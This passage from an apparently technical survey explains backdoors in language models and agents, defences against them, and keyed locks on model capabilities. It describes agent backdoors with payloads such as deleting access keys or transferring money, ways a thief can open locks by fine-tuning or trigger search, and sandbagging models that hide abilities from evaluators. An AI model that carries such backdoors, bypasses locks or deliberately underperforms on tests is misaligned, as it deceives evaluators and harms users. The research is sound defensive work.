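BEEAR, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, searches the model's internal state instead of its input and takes about six minutes. In the backdoored models they examined, the trigger shifted the state at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. BEEAR therefore adds δ to the state of the last five tokens at that layer. The inner step chooses the δ that minimises

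average of [ loss on an unwanted response − loss on a safe response ],

which pushes the model towards the unwanted response and away from the safe one. The outer step trains the weights to give the safe response despite δ, while also training on ordinary examples to preserve the model's usefulness. The two steps have different losses, so this isn't strictly a min-max problem, but the alternation is the same.

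The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must guess what kind of behaviour it causes. For the seven backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the defender guessed that the response would begin with "Sure".

A defender who has seen the payload can search more directly. SANDE, a method from Li and colleagues, places a "parrot prompt" before each ordinary prompt, a sequence of adjustable numbers where the model normally reads word embeddings. With the model's weights fixed, training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the payload. The defender then freezes the parrot prompt and overwrites it as if it were the real trigger. Li and colleagues argue that people can often recognise a bizarre response without knowing what caused it. The method still worked when the defender had only the payload's first token. However, it assumes that the payload opens the response,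 which would not hold for a security flaw halfway through a program.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, avoid guessing the payload at all. They observed that a model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and more abruptly when a trigger is present. They measure this by the average, over tokens and layers, of

1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1)),

where H_l is the state after layer l and the cosine is 1 when two states point the same way. At each step, CROW shifts the word embeddings slightly in the direction that makes this measure worse. It then trains the weights to reduce the measure under that shift, while a second term keeps the model predicting ordinary text.

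The table gives the results of all three methods, leaving out BEEAR's test on code.

| Method | What the defender supplies | Attack success before and after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 400 harmful requests, safe and unwanted responses, 300 ordinary examples | 76–95% → 0–8% (7 backdoors) | Conversation scores rose, though the backdoors had lowered some of them |
| SANDE | The payload or its first token, 10,000 clean examples | about 100% → 0–1.4% | MMLU up to 4.5 points lower |
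| CROW | 100 clean examples | 5–99% → 0–25% (30 backdoors) | Conversation scores rose for some backdoors and fell for others |

BEEAR's best-known result is on a backdoor modelled on the insecure-code one in Sleeper Agents, where it cut the attack's success rate from 47% (8 of 17 programming tasks) to 0%. With only 17 tasks, the true rate after the defence could still be as high as about 16%. The defender also had 1,000 samples of the attack's own insecure code, which a real defender would be unlikely to have. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse when the defender guesses the wrong kind of payload, for instance harmful advice when the attacker wants the model to produce particular web links. For the same reason, it could easily miss the credential theft that Zhan and colleagues planted in their software agents.

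*CROW* reports attack success consistently below 5%, but its results show four of the 30 backdoors above that level, including one at 20% and one at 25%. Giving the consistency measure slightly more weight reduced the 20% to below 3%, but a defender without the trigger couldn't have known to do this. Setting β in Neural Attention Distillation had the same problem. Min, Pham and colleagues inserted all their backdoors with LoRA, and Redwood Research found such backdoors easier to remove. They also have not tested CROW against an attacker who trains the trigger to act smoothly across layers. At a high setting, CROW cut the success of an optimised jailbreak on a model with no backdoor from 63% to 29%, so part of its effect may be a general resistance to perturbed inputs.

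### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can also try to displace the unknown backdoor by installing a new one with a known trigger, then unlearning the new one by training on its trigger with good responses. Huang and colleagues tested whether this process also removes the unknown backdoor, using 115 training sequences on their Qwen3-8B agent.

Each sequence began with an original backdoor that represented the attacker's. The researchers then trained the agent on a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload, since a defender could not know the attacker's. The triggers were a city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The payloads included deleting a folder of access keys, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money. A real defender would choose a harmless payload for the second backdoor, but these experiments drew both payloads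 from the same list of harmful actions.

The training examples also made the agent announce the trigger before acting on it, with a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" This let the researchers measure recognition (whether the phrase appears) separately from execution (whether the agent carries out the payload). The results after the second backdoor alone were as follows.

| What happened to the original backdoor | Sequences |
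|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| No result, because the second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The reported erasure rate of about 56% therefore applies to the 100 sequences in which the second backdoor took hold. In 44 of those sequences, some of the original backdoor remained. Neither the type of payload nor the choice between LoRA and full-weight training predicted the outcome. When the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor was never persistent. A defender can't match the attacker's kind of trigger without knowing what it is, but installing one backdoor of each kind might be worth testing.

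The model that wrote the attacker's training examples made a large difference to whether a backdoor survived. The researchers took five surviving backdoors that had been taught with examples from Kimi-K2.5 and taught them again with examples from Qwen3.7-Max. Both versions started with an attack success rate of 100%. After training in the second backdoor, the Kimi versions kept rates of 54–77%, whereas four of the five Qwen versions were erased. Five cases are few, but they again show that the initial success rate is a poor guide to durability.

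Unlearning the second backdoor removed almost all the original backdoors that were left. In 22 runs, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to ignore the second trigger and complete the user's task, and the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, they trained it to announce the second trigger but decline the harmful action, and the original's rate ended below 5% in 14. Many of the originals had already disappeared before the unlearning began, so the combined 35 out of 40 is not the success rate of unlearning alone.

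These figures also don't separate the effect of the second backdoor from that of further training. Ordinary SFT alone removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents, so the natural comparison is an equally long run on harmless agent records. The backdoors were also more alike than an attacker's and a defender's would be. All of them taught the agent to announce a trigger and then carry out a fixed task, although a real attacker has no reason to include the announcement. Unlearning one backdoor may therefore have weakened the routine they shared.

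Attackers can make the method less reliable by installing several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, a later defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly preserved. Unlearning the defensive backdoor still brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In another test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that backdoor. In 52 of 60 measurements, this also removed the other backdoors in the same models. The exceptions were concentrated in particular models. Unlearning an internet-address trigger helped least, and in one model it left a French-language trigger for money transfers working every time. So a defender who removes one backdoor still has reason to look for others.

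### How an old trigger acquires a new payload

In one of the rerouted sequences, the original backdoor made the agent send a file to an outsider when the user wrote in Chinese, and the second backdoor made it transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese. With both, the agent learned to write "Language trigger detected!" before acting.

The first training run probably teaches the agent two links, one from a Chinese request to the announcement and one from the announcement to sending the file. The second run contains no Chinese requests, so it likely does little to the first link. But it repeatedly follows the same announcement with a money transfer, which likely overwrites the second link. The attacker's trigger, a Chinese request, then still leads to the announcement, but the agent now transfers money instead of sending the file.

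Rerouting was often incomplete. The old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time in only eight of the 19 rerouted sequences: six of the ten whose two triggers were of the same kind, and so shared an announcement, and two of the nine whose triggers were of different kinds. This difference supports the proposed mechanism. In many of the remaining sequences, the agent recognised the old trigger but rarely carried out either payload.

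Conversely, in some sequences that Huang and colleagues counted as erased, the announcement had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new payload. The 56 erasures therefore include some agents that still behaved dangerously. If the second payload were harmless, rerouting would be much less of a problem and might even help the defender, because the harmless action would appear on unexpected inputs and could expose the attacker's trigger.

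Triggers can have unplanned effects in simpler models too. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) used 15 datasets to examine three pretrained language models fine-tuned for tasks the attacker did not have in mind. The models tended to assign inputs with the trigger to one arbitrary class of the new task. Comparing all of a model's answers with and without the trigger would reveal this, but a test that counted only the original payload would miss it, since the attacker's label may not exist in the new task. Attackers can also hide these effects. The paper presents an attack that uses additional datasets to train them away and still succeeds almost perfectly on the intended task.

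### Signs that a silent backdoor remains

Suppression means the payload stops appearing, but the link that produced it remains and the payload can return, as it did after pirate training. Removal means the link is gone. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

One sign that a backdoor has been suppressed is that the agent still recognises the trigger but doesn't act on it. Huang and colleagues trained agents to announce the second trigger and then decline to act on it. Execution stopped, while recognition stayed at 100% in all three models they checked. This proves that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but these agents had been trained to announce it. The rerouted backdoors are stronger evidence of suppression, because nothing in the later training required the agent to keep recognising the original trigger.

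The researchers also examined one model with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output words each layer's state promotes. The original backdoor transferred money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. In the backdoored model, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the defender installed and unlearned a second backdoor, the final layers promoted a normal answer, but words related to the original trigger were still among the ten most promoted at some layers.

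This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger. Before any defence, the same words were also prominent when the address was harmless, and only the last layer shifted the output towards a normal answer. The words may therefore reflect a general tendency to produce words about triggers. The researchers had also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination data instead of ordinary text, which could make such words more likely to appear.

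Relearning experiments give stronger evidence that a backdoor can return after it seems to have been removed. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers that five defences had apparently cleaned, using five passes over 1,000 images. These included fewer than 1% of the original attack's poisoned images, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The backdoor came back quickly after every defence, including I-BAU and a newer method that reconstructs the trigger. For two of the best defences, recovery averaged about 82% and 85%.

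Two comparisons show that the retraining wasn't simply installing a new backdoor. After the same training, the attack success rate stayed low both in networks that had never had a backdoor and in networks cleaned with real triggered images and their correct labels, which is equivalent to overwriting a known trigger. With this cleaning, the average rate in one CIFAR-10 network rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

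To explain the difference, the researchers mixed the weights of each cleaned network with those of its backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W_backdoored + t × W_cleaned

At t = 1 the mixture is the cleaned network, and lowering t moves it back towards the backdoored one. When more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights, most of the cleaned networks regained an attack success rate above 20%. Those cleaned with the real trigger stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored share passed 80%. The other defences had stopped the payload but left the weights closer to values at which it worked.

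The remedy that Min, Qin and colleagues propose follows from this. At each step, their method computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights,

W + ρ (W_backdoored − W) / ‖W_backdoored − W‖,

and applies that gradient to the current weights W. The backdoor is still partly active at the shifted point, so training continues to receive a signal after the payload has disappeared at W itself. With reconstructed triggers in place of the real one, this kept the average attack success rate after retraining at 4–5% on CIFAR-10, though it reached 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The cost in accuracy was about two points on the first and five on the second. Training on the same kind of reconstructed triggers without the shift had not prevented relearning, so the problem lay at least partly in how the defence used them.

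An attacker may not need to retrain the deployed model. The researchers trained a small network to add faint noise to triggered images, so that a cleaned classifier responded to them as its retrained copy would. The noise raised attack success by 66 points on average and barely affected networks that had never had a backdoor. Preparing it still required a retrained copy of the cleaned classifier. Noise prepared against one defence worked less well against the others, with an average success rate of 32%.

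### A test for removal

The spam filter shows how to tell removing a backdoor from suppressing it. Both filters below block triggered spam, but only the first still has the link. Suppose each filter is trained further in one of two ways. Either harmless training returns the shared term to −3, or the filter learns from triggered messages labelled "let through", one per step at a learning rate of 1.

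| Filter | Triggered spam gets through now | After harmless training returns b to −3 | Steps to relearn the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed backdoor (b = −7, w = 6) | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1 |
| No backdoor (b = −7, w = 0) | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4 |

For a real model, the relearning test needs a control copy of the model that never had the backdoor but went through the same defence. The tester trains both models on the same few triggered examples and measures attack success every few steps. If the cleaned model learns the payload faster than the control, part of the backdoor survived. Without the control, a tester could mistake new learning for the return of an old backdoor, especially in language models, where very few triggered examples can be enough to install a new one.

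Training on harmless data can give even clearer evidence of suppression, because the data contains neither the trigger nor the payload and so can't teach the link between them. If the payload returns during this training and nothing similar happens in the control, the link must have been there all along. The result is less conclusive if the payload doesn't return, since a different dataset or a higher learning rate might still bring it back. Both tests require the real trigger to measure the result, so a developer can use them to check a defence on a planted backdoor but not to rule out an unknown backdoor in a downloaded model.

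## How locks tie a model's capabilities to a secret key

The owner of a locked model wants the link between trigger and behaviour to last, and wants only one secret input to activate that behaviour. In most designs, the model learns this link from its training data, as it would learn a backdoor. The designs differ in what the model does without the key and in whether any part of the secret lies outside the weights.

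### What goes into the training data

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to test elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do, and not as a product. To find out whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model hides from its evaluators, they needed models whose hidden abilities they already knew. Their training set has two halves:

D_lock = {(x, y) : y drawn from π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y drawn from π_strong(x)}

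Here x is a problem, pwd is the password, and π_weak and π_strong are the two models that supply the answers. For programming problems, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that its answers would at least be serious attempts. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a single model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contains the password and the weak model's answers when it doesn't.

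The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In the weak half, 20% of the problems had no password and 80% had a wrong one, such as a random identifier, a chess opening or a remark about swordfish. The wrong passwords taught the model to respond to one particular sentence instead of to any odd text around the problem. The lock also held for categories of problem that were not in the locking data.

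SudoLM, the design of Liu and colleagues, restricts knowledge and makes the model refuse instead of answering badly. The key consists of ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary, and an authorised user puts it in the system prompt. Liu and colleagues train the model with DPO. For a protected question with the key, the model should prefer a detailed answer to a refusal, and without the key it should prefer the refusal. The loss for a keyed question is

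−log σ( β log [f(y_w | k, x) / f_ref(y_w | k, x)] − β log [f(y_l | k, x) / f_ref(y_l | k, x)] )

Here, k is the key, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, f is the model in training and f_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does. Questions on public topics get the same loss without k. Liu and colleagues write their objective as the sum of these two terms, but the lock also needs a third term for protected questions without the key. Their description of the data includes such questions, and the model would not learn to refuse without them.

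Another design, *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is for companies that fine-tune a model through someone else's service and worry that their login credentials for it will leak. It puts the wake words "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the company's training questions and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the other 10% of the questions unchanged but replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." No question without the wake words keeps its correct answer, because such examples would teach the model to work without the key.

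The idea came from a lock for image models. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use an image generator to edit 95% of the training images according to a short text prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and keep the correct labels. The remaining 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label. Each edited image is a blend,

x′ = (1 − γ)x + γG(x, key prompt),

where G is the image generator and γ sets the strength of the edit. An authorised user has to edit every new image in the same way before showing it to the model.

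Editing the whole image mattered. When Gao and colleagues instead used a small patch as the key, like the one in *BadNets*, the model still classified 92.7% of pet photographs correctly without it. An attacker's backdoor can work with a small patch because most of the training images are clean and correctly labelled. A lock reverses the proportions of clean and patched images, so a model that ignores the patch is already right on 95% of its training data.

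Khan's K-OTG starts from similar data. The model learns to give the normal answer with a key and to output a single marker meaning "blocked" without one. Unlike the other designs, K-OTG also adds a secret transformation of the model's internal state.

### Right key, wrong key and no key

These locks reduce performance only slightly when the user supplies the right key. SudoLM's locked Llama-3-8B model averaged 92.5 on medical answers graded by GPT-4, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on medical answers without a lock and 81.2 for the original model. The locked model's MMLU score was 63.9%, down from 65.2%.

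It is harder to tell how often the lock leaks, because Liu and colleagues report a single score for how often the model chose correctly between answering and refusing across all questions. The locked Llama-3 model chose correctly on 99.8% of the medical test. A model that answered everything scored 60%, so 40% of the questions called for a refusal. The locked model never refused wrongly, so its errors, 0.2% of the test, were all answers it should have withheld. It therefore answered about 0.5% of the medical questions asked without the key.

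The same calculation gives less favorable results for the second lock, which protects facts about 20 invented authors. Only one question in eleven called for a refusal, so a model with no lock would score 90.9%. The Llama-3 model scored 94.75%, and its precision and recall imply that it answered about 11% of the protected questions without the key. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model answered about 17%. Only the 13-billion-parameter model, which answered about 1%, refused nearly all of them. The test seems to count whether a model answered, not whether it answered correctly, so some of these answers may have been wrong.

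The locks of Su and colleagues have a similar weakness. With the wake words, six open models correctly answered 50–82% of the questions in XieZhi, a large multiple-choice test, within about three percentage points of the same models fine-tuned without a lock. Without the wake words, they answered fewer than 4%. The locks blocked less on other data. GPT-4o mini, locked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, answered 1% of multiple-choice questions without the wake words but 19% of questions from medical conversations. Su and colleagues define this response rate as the share of correct answers, but unlocked models score 100% on it with far lower accuracy, so it must count any reply that isn't a refusal.

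A wrong key is often a harder test for a lock than no key. In one model with the wake word "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked the model almost completely, and even the unrelated word "Spark" made it answer a third of the questions. The invented name "SylphicMind" worked better as a wake word. Two imitations of it and three unrelated strings unlocked almost nothing, but "EtherealMind" unlocked the model on 99.8% of questions.

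This may be because the 10% of training questions with refusals have no wake words at all, so the model never has to distinguish "Vivid" from "Bright". Training with wrong passwords, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, would be an easy remedy, especially if some of them closely resembled the real one. Building the key around the model's name adds another risk, because customers and employees may well know the name.

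A wrong key can also partly unlock a model when the key is an image edit. On the pet photographs, a vision model with the oil-pastel lock was 92.1% accurate on images edited with the correct prompt and 15.1% accurate on unedited ones. With guessed prompts, accuracy averaged 62.8%, apparently because many edits change an image in similar ways. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 6.5% by adding a LoRA, which the attacker didn't have, to the image generator. When the attacker had ten edited images and asked GPT-4V to guess the prompt from them, accuracy was 68.5% if the lock used the standard generator and 37.2% if it used the modified one.

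Their lock on a chest X-ray model was weaker, even without any guessing. They scored models by the probability of ranking a random image with a disease above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for random ranking. An ordinary model scored 0.84. The locked model scored 0.83 on edited images and 0.70 on unedited ones, so a thief would still have much of the model's ability.

These papers use different models and measures, so their figures don't show which base models are easiest to lock. *Backdoor4Good* is more useful for that comparison because Li and colleagues trained the same four behaviours into four models with the same LoRA recipe. One behaviour is an access lock. If the system prompt contains a marker, the model announces that it has granted medical access and gives a privileged response; otherwise, it gives a disclaimer and refers the user elsewhere. Gemma-2-9B made the announcement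 on 82% of inputs with the marker, and the other three models made it on all of them. No model made it without the marker.

These rates show that the models switch reliably between two kinds of response. The researchers counted the announcement and didn't measure the accuracy of the answers, so the rates don't establish that the medical knowledge is inaccessible without the marker. Some of their checks for damage to general ability are also weak. Every locked model scored exactly 50% on RTE, a two-choice test, which is no better than guessing and leaves no room for a decline.

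The table puts the designs side by side, though the measures differ from row to row.

| Lock and test | Right key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Imitates the strong model | Imitates the weak model | Imitates the weak model |
| SudoLM, Llama-3-8B, medical questions | Answers all | Answers none (30 random keys) | Answers about 0.5% |
| IdentityLock, XieZhi questions | 50–82% correct (six models) | 0–61% correct, depending on the key | Answers 0–4% |
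| ModelLock, pet photographs | 92% correct | 63% correct, or 6% with a modified image generator | 15% correct |
| K-OTG, Llama-3.2-3B | Useful reply to 93–96% of prompts | Useful reply to 3–8% | Blocked |
| *Backdoor4Good*, access lock, four models | Grants access on 82–100% of inputs | Not measured | Never grants access |

Liu and colleagues report that the lock on the invented authors also rejected every wrong key. This is hard to reconcile with the 11% and 17% that leaked with no key, unless the model refuses more often with a wrong key than with none.

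### Several roles and several keys

SudoLM has a single fixed key and only two levels of access, which Liu and colleagues list as limitations. If the key leaks, the owner can't simply change it, because the model has learned that particular string. A hospital might also want doctors, pharmacists and receptionists to have different access to one model, which two levels can't provide.

K-OTG has one key each for general questions, programming and mathematics. In Khan's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the correct key produced a useful reply of the right kind for 93–96% of prompts, while a key for another category did so for 3–8%. The tests used only about 20 examples for each of the main benchmarks.

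Other results suggest that keys can interfere with one another. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password, their models performed worse with the right password, and better without it, than models with a single password. The effect was strongest when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. Li and colleagues put all four of their triggered behaviours into one model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept all four nearly intact, but in Gemma-2-9B the access lock became much less reliable while the other three still worked. An owner who adds a role therefore has to retest the old keys.

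Some designs from 2026 avoid training a separate key for each role. *Permit* (2026) argues that keeping a separate LoRA or fixed policy for every role becomes impractical as roles and permission levels multiply. It instead adjusts the model's internal representations according to the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar without training, by steering the internal state towards content that the user is allowed to see. Both designs rely on a step performed while the model is running, and anyone who ran the weights themselves could leave that step out. They therefore suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

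### What an attacker with the weights still lacks

A thief who copies the weights and all the code of a password-locked model, SudoLM or IdentityLock lacks only the text of the key. The stolen weights contain both the capability and the rule that checks for the key, whereas an encrypted file is unreadable without its key. With ModelLock, the thief has the complete classifier but lacks the key prompt, the editing settings and possibly the modified image generator.

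K-OTG seems to go further, because part of its secret stays on the owner's server. Just before the model's last layer, which turns the internal state H into scores for the next token, Khan inserts a transformation

T = P S (I − 2v₁v₁ᵀ) … (I − 2v_k v_kᵀ).

P reorders the components of H, S flips the signs of some of them, and each remaining factor reflects H in a plane set by a vector vᵢ. The server derives P, S and the vectors from its secret and a number that changes with every request. If the user has the right key, the inverse transformation restores H. Otherwise, the last layer receives a scrambled state, though in normal service the software returns the block marker to users without the right key and doesn't run the model.

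Khan's own check suggests that the weights don't depend on a particular T, and so don't need the secret. For all six test prompts, the keyed output was identical under five different random transformations, as expected if T and its inverse cancel exactly. A thief could therefore delete the scrambling step from the code and run the model normally. The model would still be trained to print the block marker when there is no key, but that behaviour is in the LoRA matrices, which the thief can also remove. Removing them would lose what the LoRA training added, mainly better summaries, but the original Llama model was better at Khan's maths problems. Khan acknowledges that the lock works only if nobody can bypass the scrambling step and the server's secret stays safe.

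For a secret outside the weights to hinder a thief, the weights must be wrong without it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) does this by distorting the model at chosen positions. At position j, the model needs a correction of 1/α_j to work properly, and the owner splits it into two factors:

1/α_j = r_emb,j × r_key,j

The released weights contain the first factor but not the second, which the owner derives from a master key. For example, if α_j = 4 and r_key,j = 0.8, the weights contain 0.3125, which must be multiplied by 0.8 to give the required 0.25. The same master key also yields separate keys for individual users.

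Unlike with K-OTG, the thief now lacks numbers that the computation needs. But those numbers may be much easier to recover than the master key. The thief could treat each missing factor as an adjustable parameter and fit it on a few examples, without reversing the function that produced 0.8.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a lock for models whose weights anyone may download. The key specifies how to rearrange a small subset of the weights. The owner applies the rearrangement and trains the resulting model on the restricted capability, which in the paper's examples was a new language, a set of invented facts or the ability to follow instructions. Without the key, a downloader has all the weights but doesn't know the arrangement that provides this capability, and the weights run as an ordinary public model. With the key, the instruction-following model won more than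 85% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, which tests that ability. The paper reports no leakage into the public model.

*SpanKey* (2026) uses vectors as keys and adds them to the internal state partway through the network. Valid keys come from a secret subspace, a small set of directions within a much larger space, so the owner can issue a different key each time. But if the subspace has eight dimensions, anyone who collects eight independent keys can reconstruct it and make new valid ones. *SpanKey* does not claim to encrypt the weights or provide cryptographic secrecy.

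### Why a key that nobody can guess may not protect the model

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible ten-token keys is

32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵.

At a billion guesses per second, trying half of the possible keys would take about 2 × 10²⁸ years. A wake word chosen from a list of 100,000 dictionary words offers far less protection, because an attacker needs at most 100,000 guesses, and fewer if synonyms also work. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice and block such a search, but it can't see one run on a stolen copy.

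The large number also depends on every wrong key being equally useless. If the model's replies changed noticeably each time one more token was right, an attacker could find the tokens one by one, in at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 guesses. Liu and colleagues conclude from their tests that SudoLM requires an exact match, but they tried only random keys, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. A random ten-token key has only about a 0.03% chance of having even one correct token in the right place, so these tests provide little evidence about keys that are nearly correct. Changing one or two tokens of the real key would be a better test. The concern is reasonable, because strings that resembled the trigger for Souly and colleagues' German-speaking backdoor sometimes activated it just after the poisoning.

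Rather than guess blindly, a thief who has the weights can also use defenders' methods for reconstructing triggers to search for an input that makes the locked model stop refusing. Any input that does this will work, even if it doesn't resemble the key.

An attacker who fine-tunes a locked model doesn't have to search for the key, because they change the weights instead of trying different inputs on fixed weights. The original spam filter can serve as an example of a locked model, with the key as its trigger and a good answer as its payload. Training it on good answers to unkeyed questions raises the shared term. At a learning rate of 1, four steps raise the probability of a good answer without the key from 0.05 to more than one half. The key's own weight doesn't change, and the attacker learns nothing about the key. A thousand-token key would make no difference, because the calculation doesn't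 depend on the number of possible keys.

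## Whether outsiders can fine-tune a lock away

An outsider who wants to open a lock can train directly on the behaviour they want to change, because it occurs on inputs without the key, which are ordinary questions that anyone can write. A defender who wants to remove an unknown backdoor can't do this, because they have to change what the model does on inputs that contain the trigger, and they can't make any.

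By the first-order rule, a clean step can raise or lower a backdoor's loss, because the clean and backdoor gradients come from different inputs. For a lock, let L_open be the loss on good answers to questions without the key, and let G_open be its gradient. The outsider trains on exactly this loss, so a small step of size η changes it by about

−η (G_open · G_open) = −η‖G_open‖²,

which is never positive.

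The gradient is also larger for an outsider opening a lock than it was for the defender. Suppose the spam filter lets an ordinary message through with probability 0.05. Training it to block such messages, as the defender did, gives the shared term a gradient of 0.05. Training it to let them through, as the outsider would, gives a gradient of −0.95. The worse a locked model's answers are without the key, the larger the gradient from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) against the lock.

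This argument gives the direction in which each training step moves the weights, but not how far they have to move or whether opening the lock for some questions opens it for others. It assumes that the outsider has good answers to train on, or can at least recognise them, and that ordinary questions pass through the weights that hold the capability. The second assumption may be false for the lock that stores its capability in a secret rearrangement of the weights, where training without the key might only improve the public model.

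### Opening a lock with good answers

Greenblatt and colleagues ran the most direct test. They locked models on four tasks, then trained them on good answers to questions that didn't include the password. They used full-weight fine-tuning and different problems for locking and unlocking.

| Task | Locked model | Imitates without the password | Source of the good answers | Good answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
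| Programming | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations by GPT-4 | A few, but performance stays well below the keyed level |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct labels | A few hundred |

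The last column gives the number of answers that recovered most of the keyed performance. On the first three tasks, 512 answers did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A model can memorise a few multiple-choice labels without starting to answer other questions properly.

The shortfall in explaining mistakes is probably due more to the training data than to the lock. The keyed behaviour on that task came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the reference explanations. When the researchers trained on the strong model's explanations instead, unkeyed performance came very close to the keyed level.

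To unlock a model with a single good answer, the researchers trained it on that answer between 256 and 1,024 times. They kept whichever of three run lengths gave the best test score, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. Even so, unlocking the programming ability took much less training than locking it. The locking data contained about 1,535 problems, each with a strong and a weak answer, and the model made eight passes through them, for about 24,600 examples. At the same learning rate, unlocking with one answer used between 1% and 4% as many. A typical unlocking run took about an hour on one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

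The form of the key made little difference. In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with a difference in language and format, training a model to solve maths problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions removed the lock, even though the data used to create it had contained no correct solutions in that format. The ability carried over from English once training stopped suppressing it.

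### How far the opening spreads

An outsider may have good answers for only some of the domains a lock covers, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 answers from one domain and measured performance on the others. Training on one branch of mathematics, or on problems of one difficulty, fully unlocked the rest of the dataset. On MMLU, results varied by domain but were usually as good as those from training on questions from every domain. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on good answers for one also unlocked the other.

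Fine-tuning that unlocked one capability also unlocked others, even when each had its own password and the training used far fewer than 512 answers. These locks were weaker because the separate passwords had interfered with one another, so there was less performance to recover. The result still fits the argument, since training without any key changes how a model treats unkeyed questions in general. An owner who gives each department a separate key therefore shouldn't expect the other locks to hold once an outsider has opened one.

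*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this also works on larger models with more carefully designed locks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led the study, which divided researchers into two teams. A red team trained models to hide capabilities during tests (sandbagging), and a blue team tried to identify those models. The red team made two locks by training copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

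The first model, Cedar, performs worse on a broad range of tasks unless a string of reserved tokens comes before the system prompt. The second, Oak, performs worse only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text on a computer. Oak's key is indenting the list of available tools by two spaces instead of the usual four.

Fine-tuning for many passes on one correct demonstration from a Claude model opened both locks for the task shown in the demonstration. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its key. Oak's score on the capture-the-flag exercises rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from the real key.

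Oak's extra 22 points can't all be attributed to lifting the restriction, because the demonstration may also have taught it a better way to use the tools. Taylor and colleagues report that a single demonstration sometimes raised scores in models with no lock too, by 10 points in two cases. A rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a lock existed, and its size can overstate how much a lock was hiding.

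The two models responded very differently to training on demonstrations from other tasks. Training on a single answer to a difficult science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the capture-the-flag exercises and 41 points on noughts and crosses. Such demonstrations barely changed Oak's capture-the-flag score. One of them raised Oak's score by 7 points on the reasoning questions it came from, so the training had worked, but it had no effect on the locked capability.

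Oak shows that the asymmetry doesn't hold for every outsider. An outsider has to train on inputs that the lock governs, and Oak's lock governs only hacking tasks. A thief who wants Oak's hacking skills would train on those tasks anyway. An auditor who doesn't know which capability is locked is more like a defender facing an unknown backdoor, and could train on several other tasks without finding anything.

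Cedar's lock spread to other tasks for much the same reason that the unlocking did. The red team trained the lock on school maths problems, conversations and web text, but on none of the test tasks, so the model learned to imitate the weaker model almost everywhere. A lock that covers tasks its owner never listed may be easier to remove by fine-tuning on any one of them.

Training the models to stop refusing requests, an easier approach that needs no demonstrations of the locked task, did not open either lock. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks also fell. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers had opened password locks this way, often with data much closer to the locked tasks. Cedar and Oak hide their abilities by answering badly, so training against refusals does little to improve their answers.

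### When the outsider has only poor answers or a score
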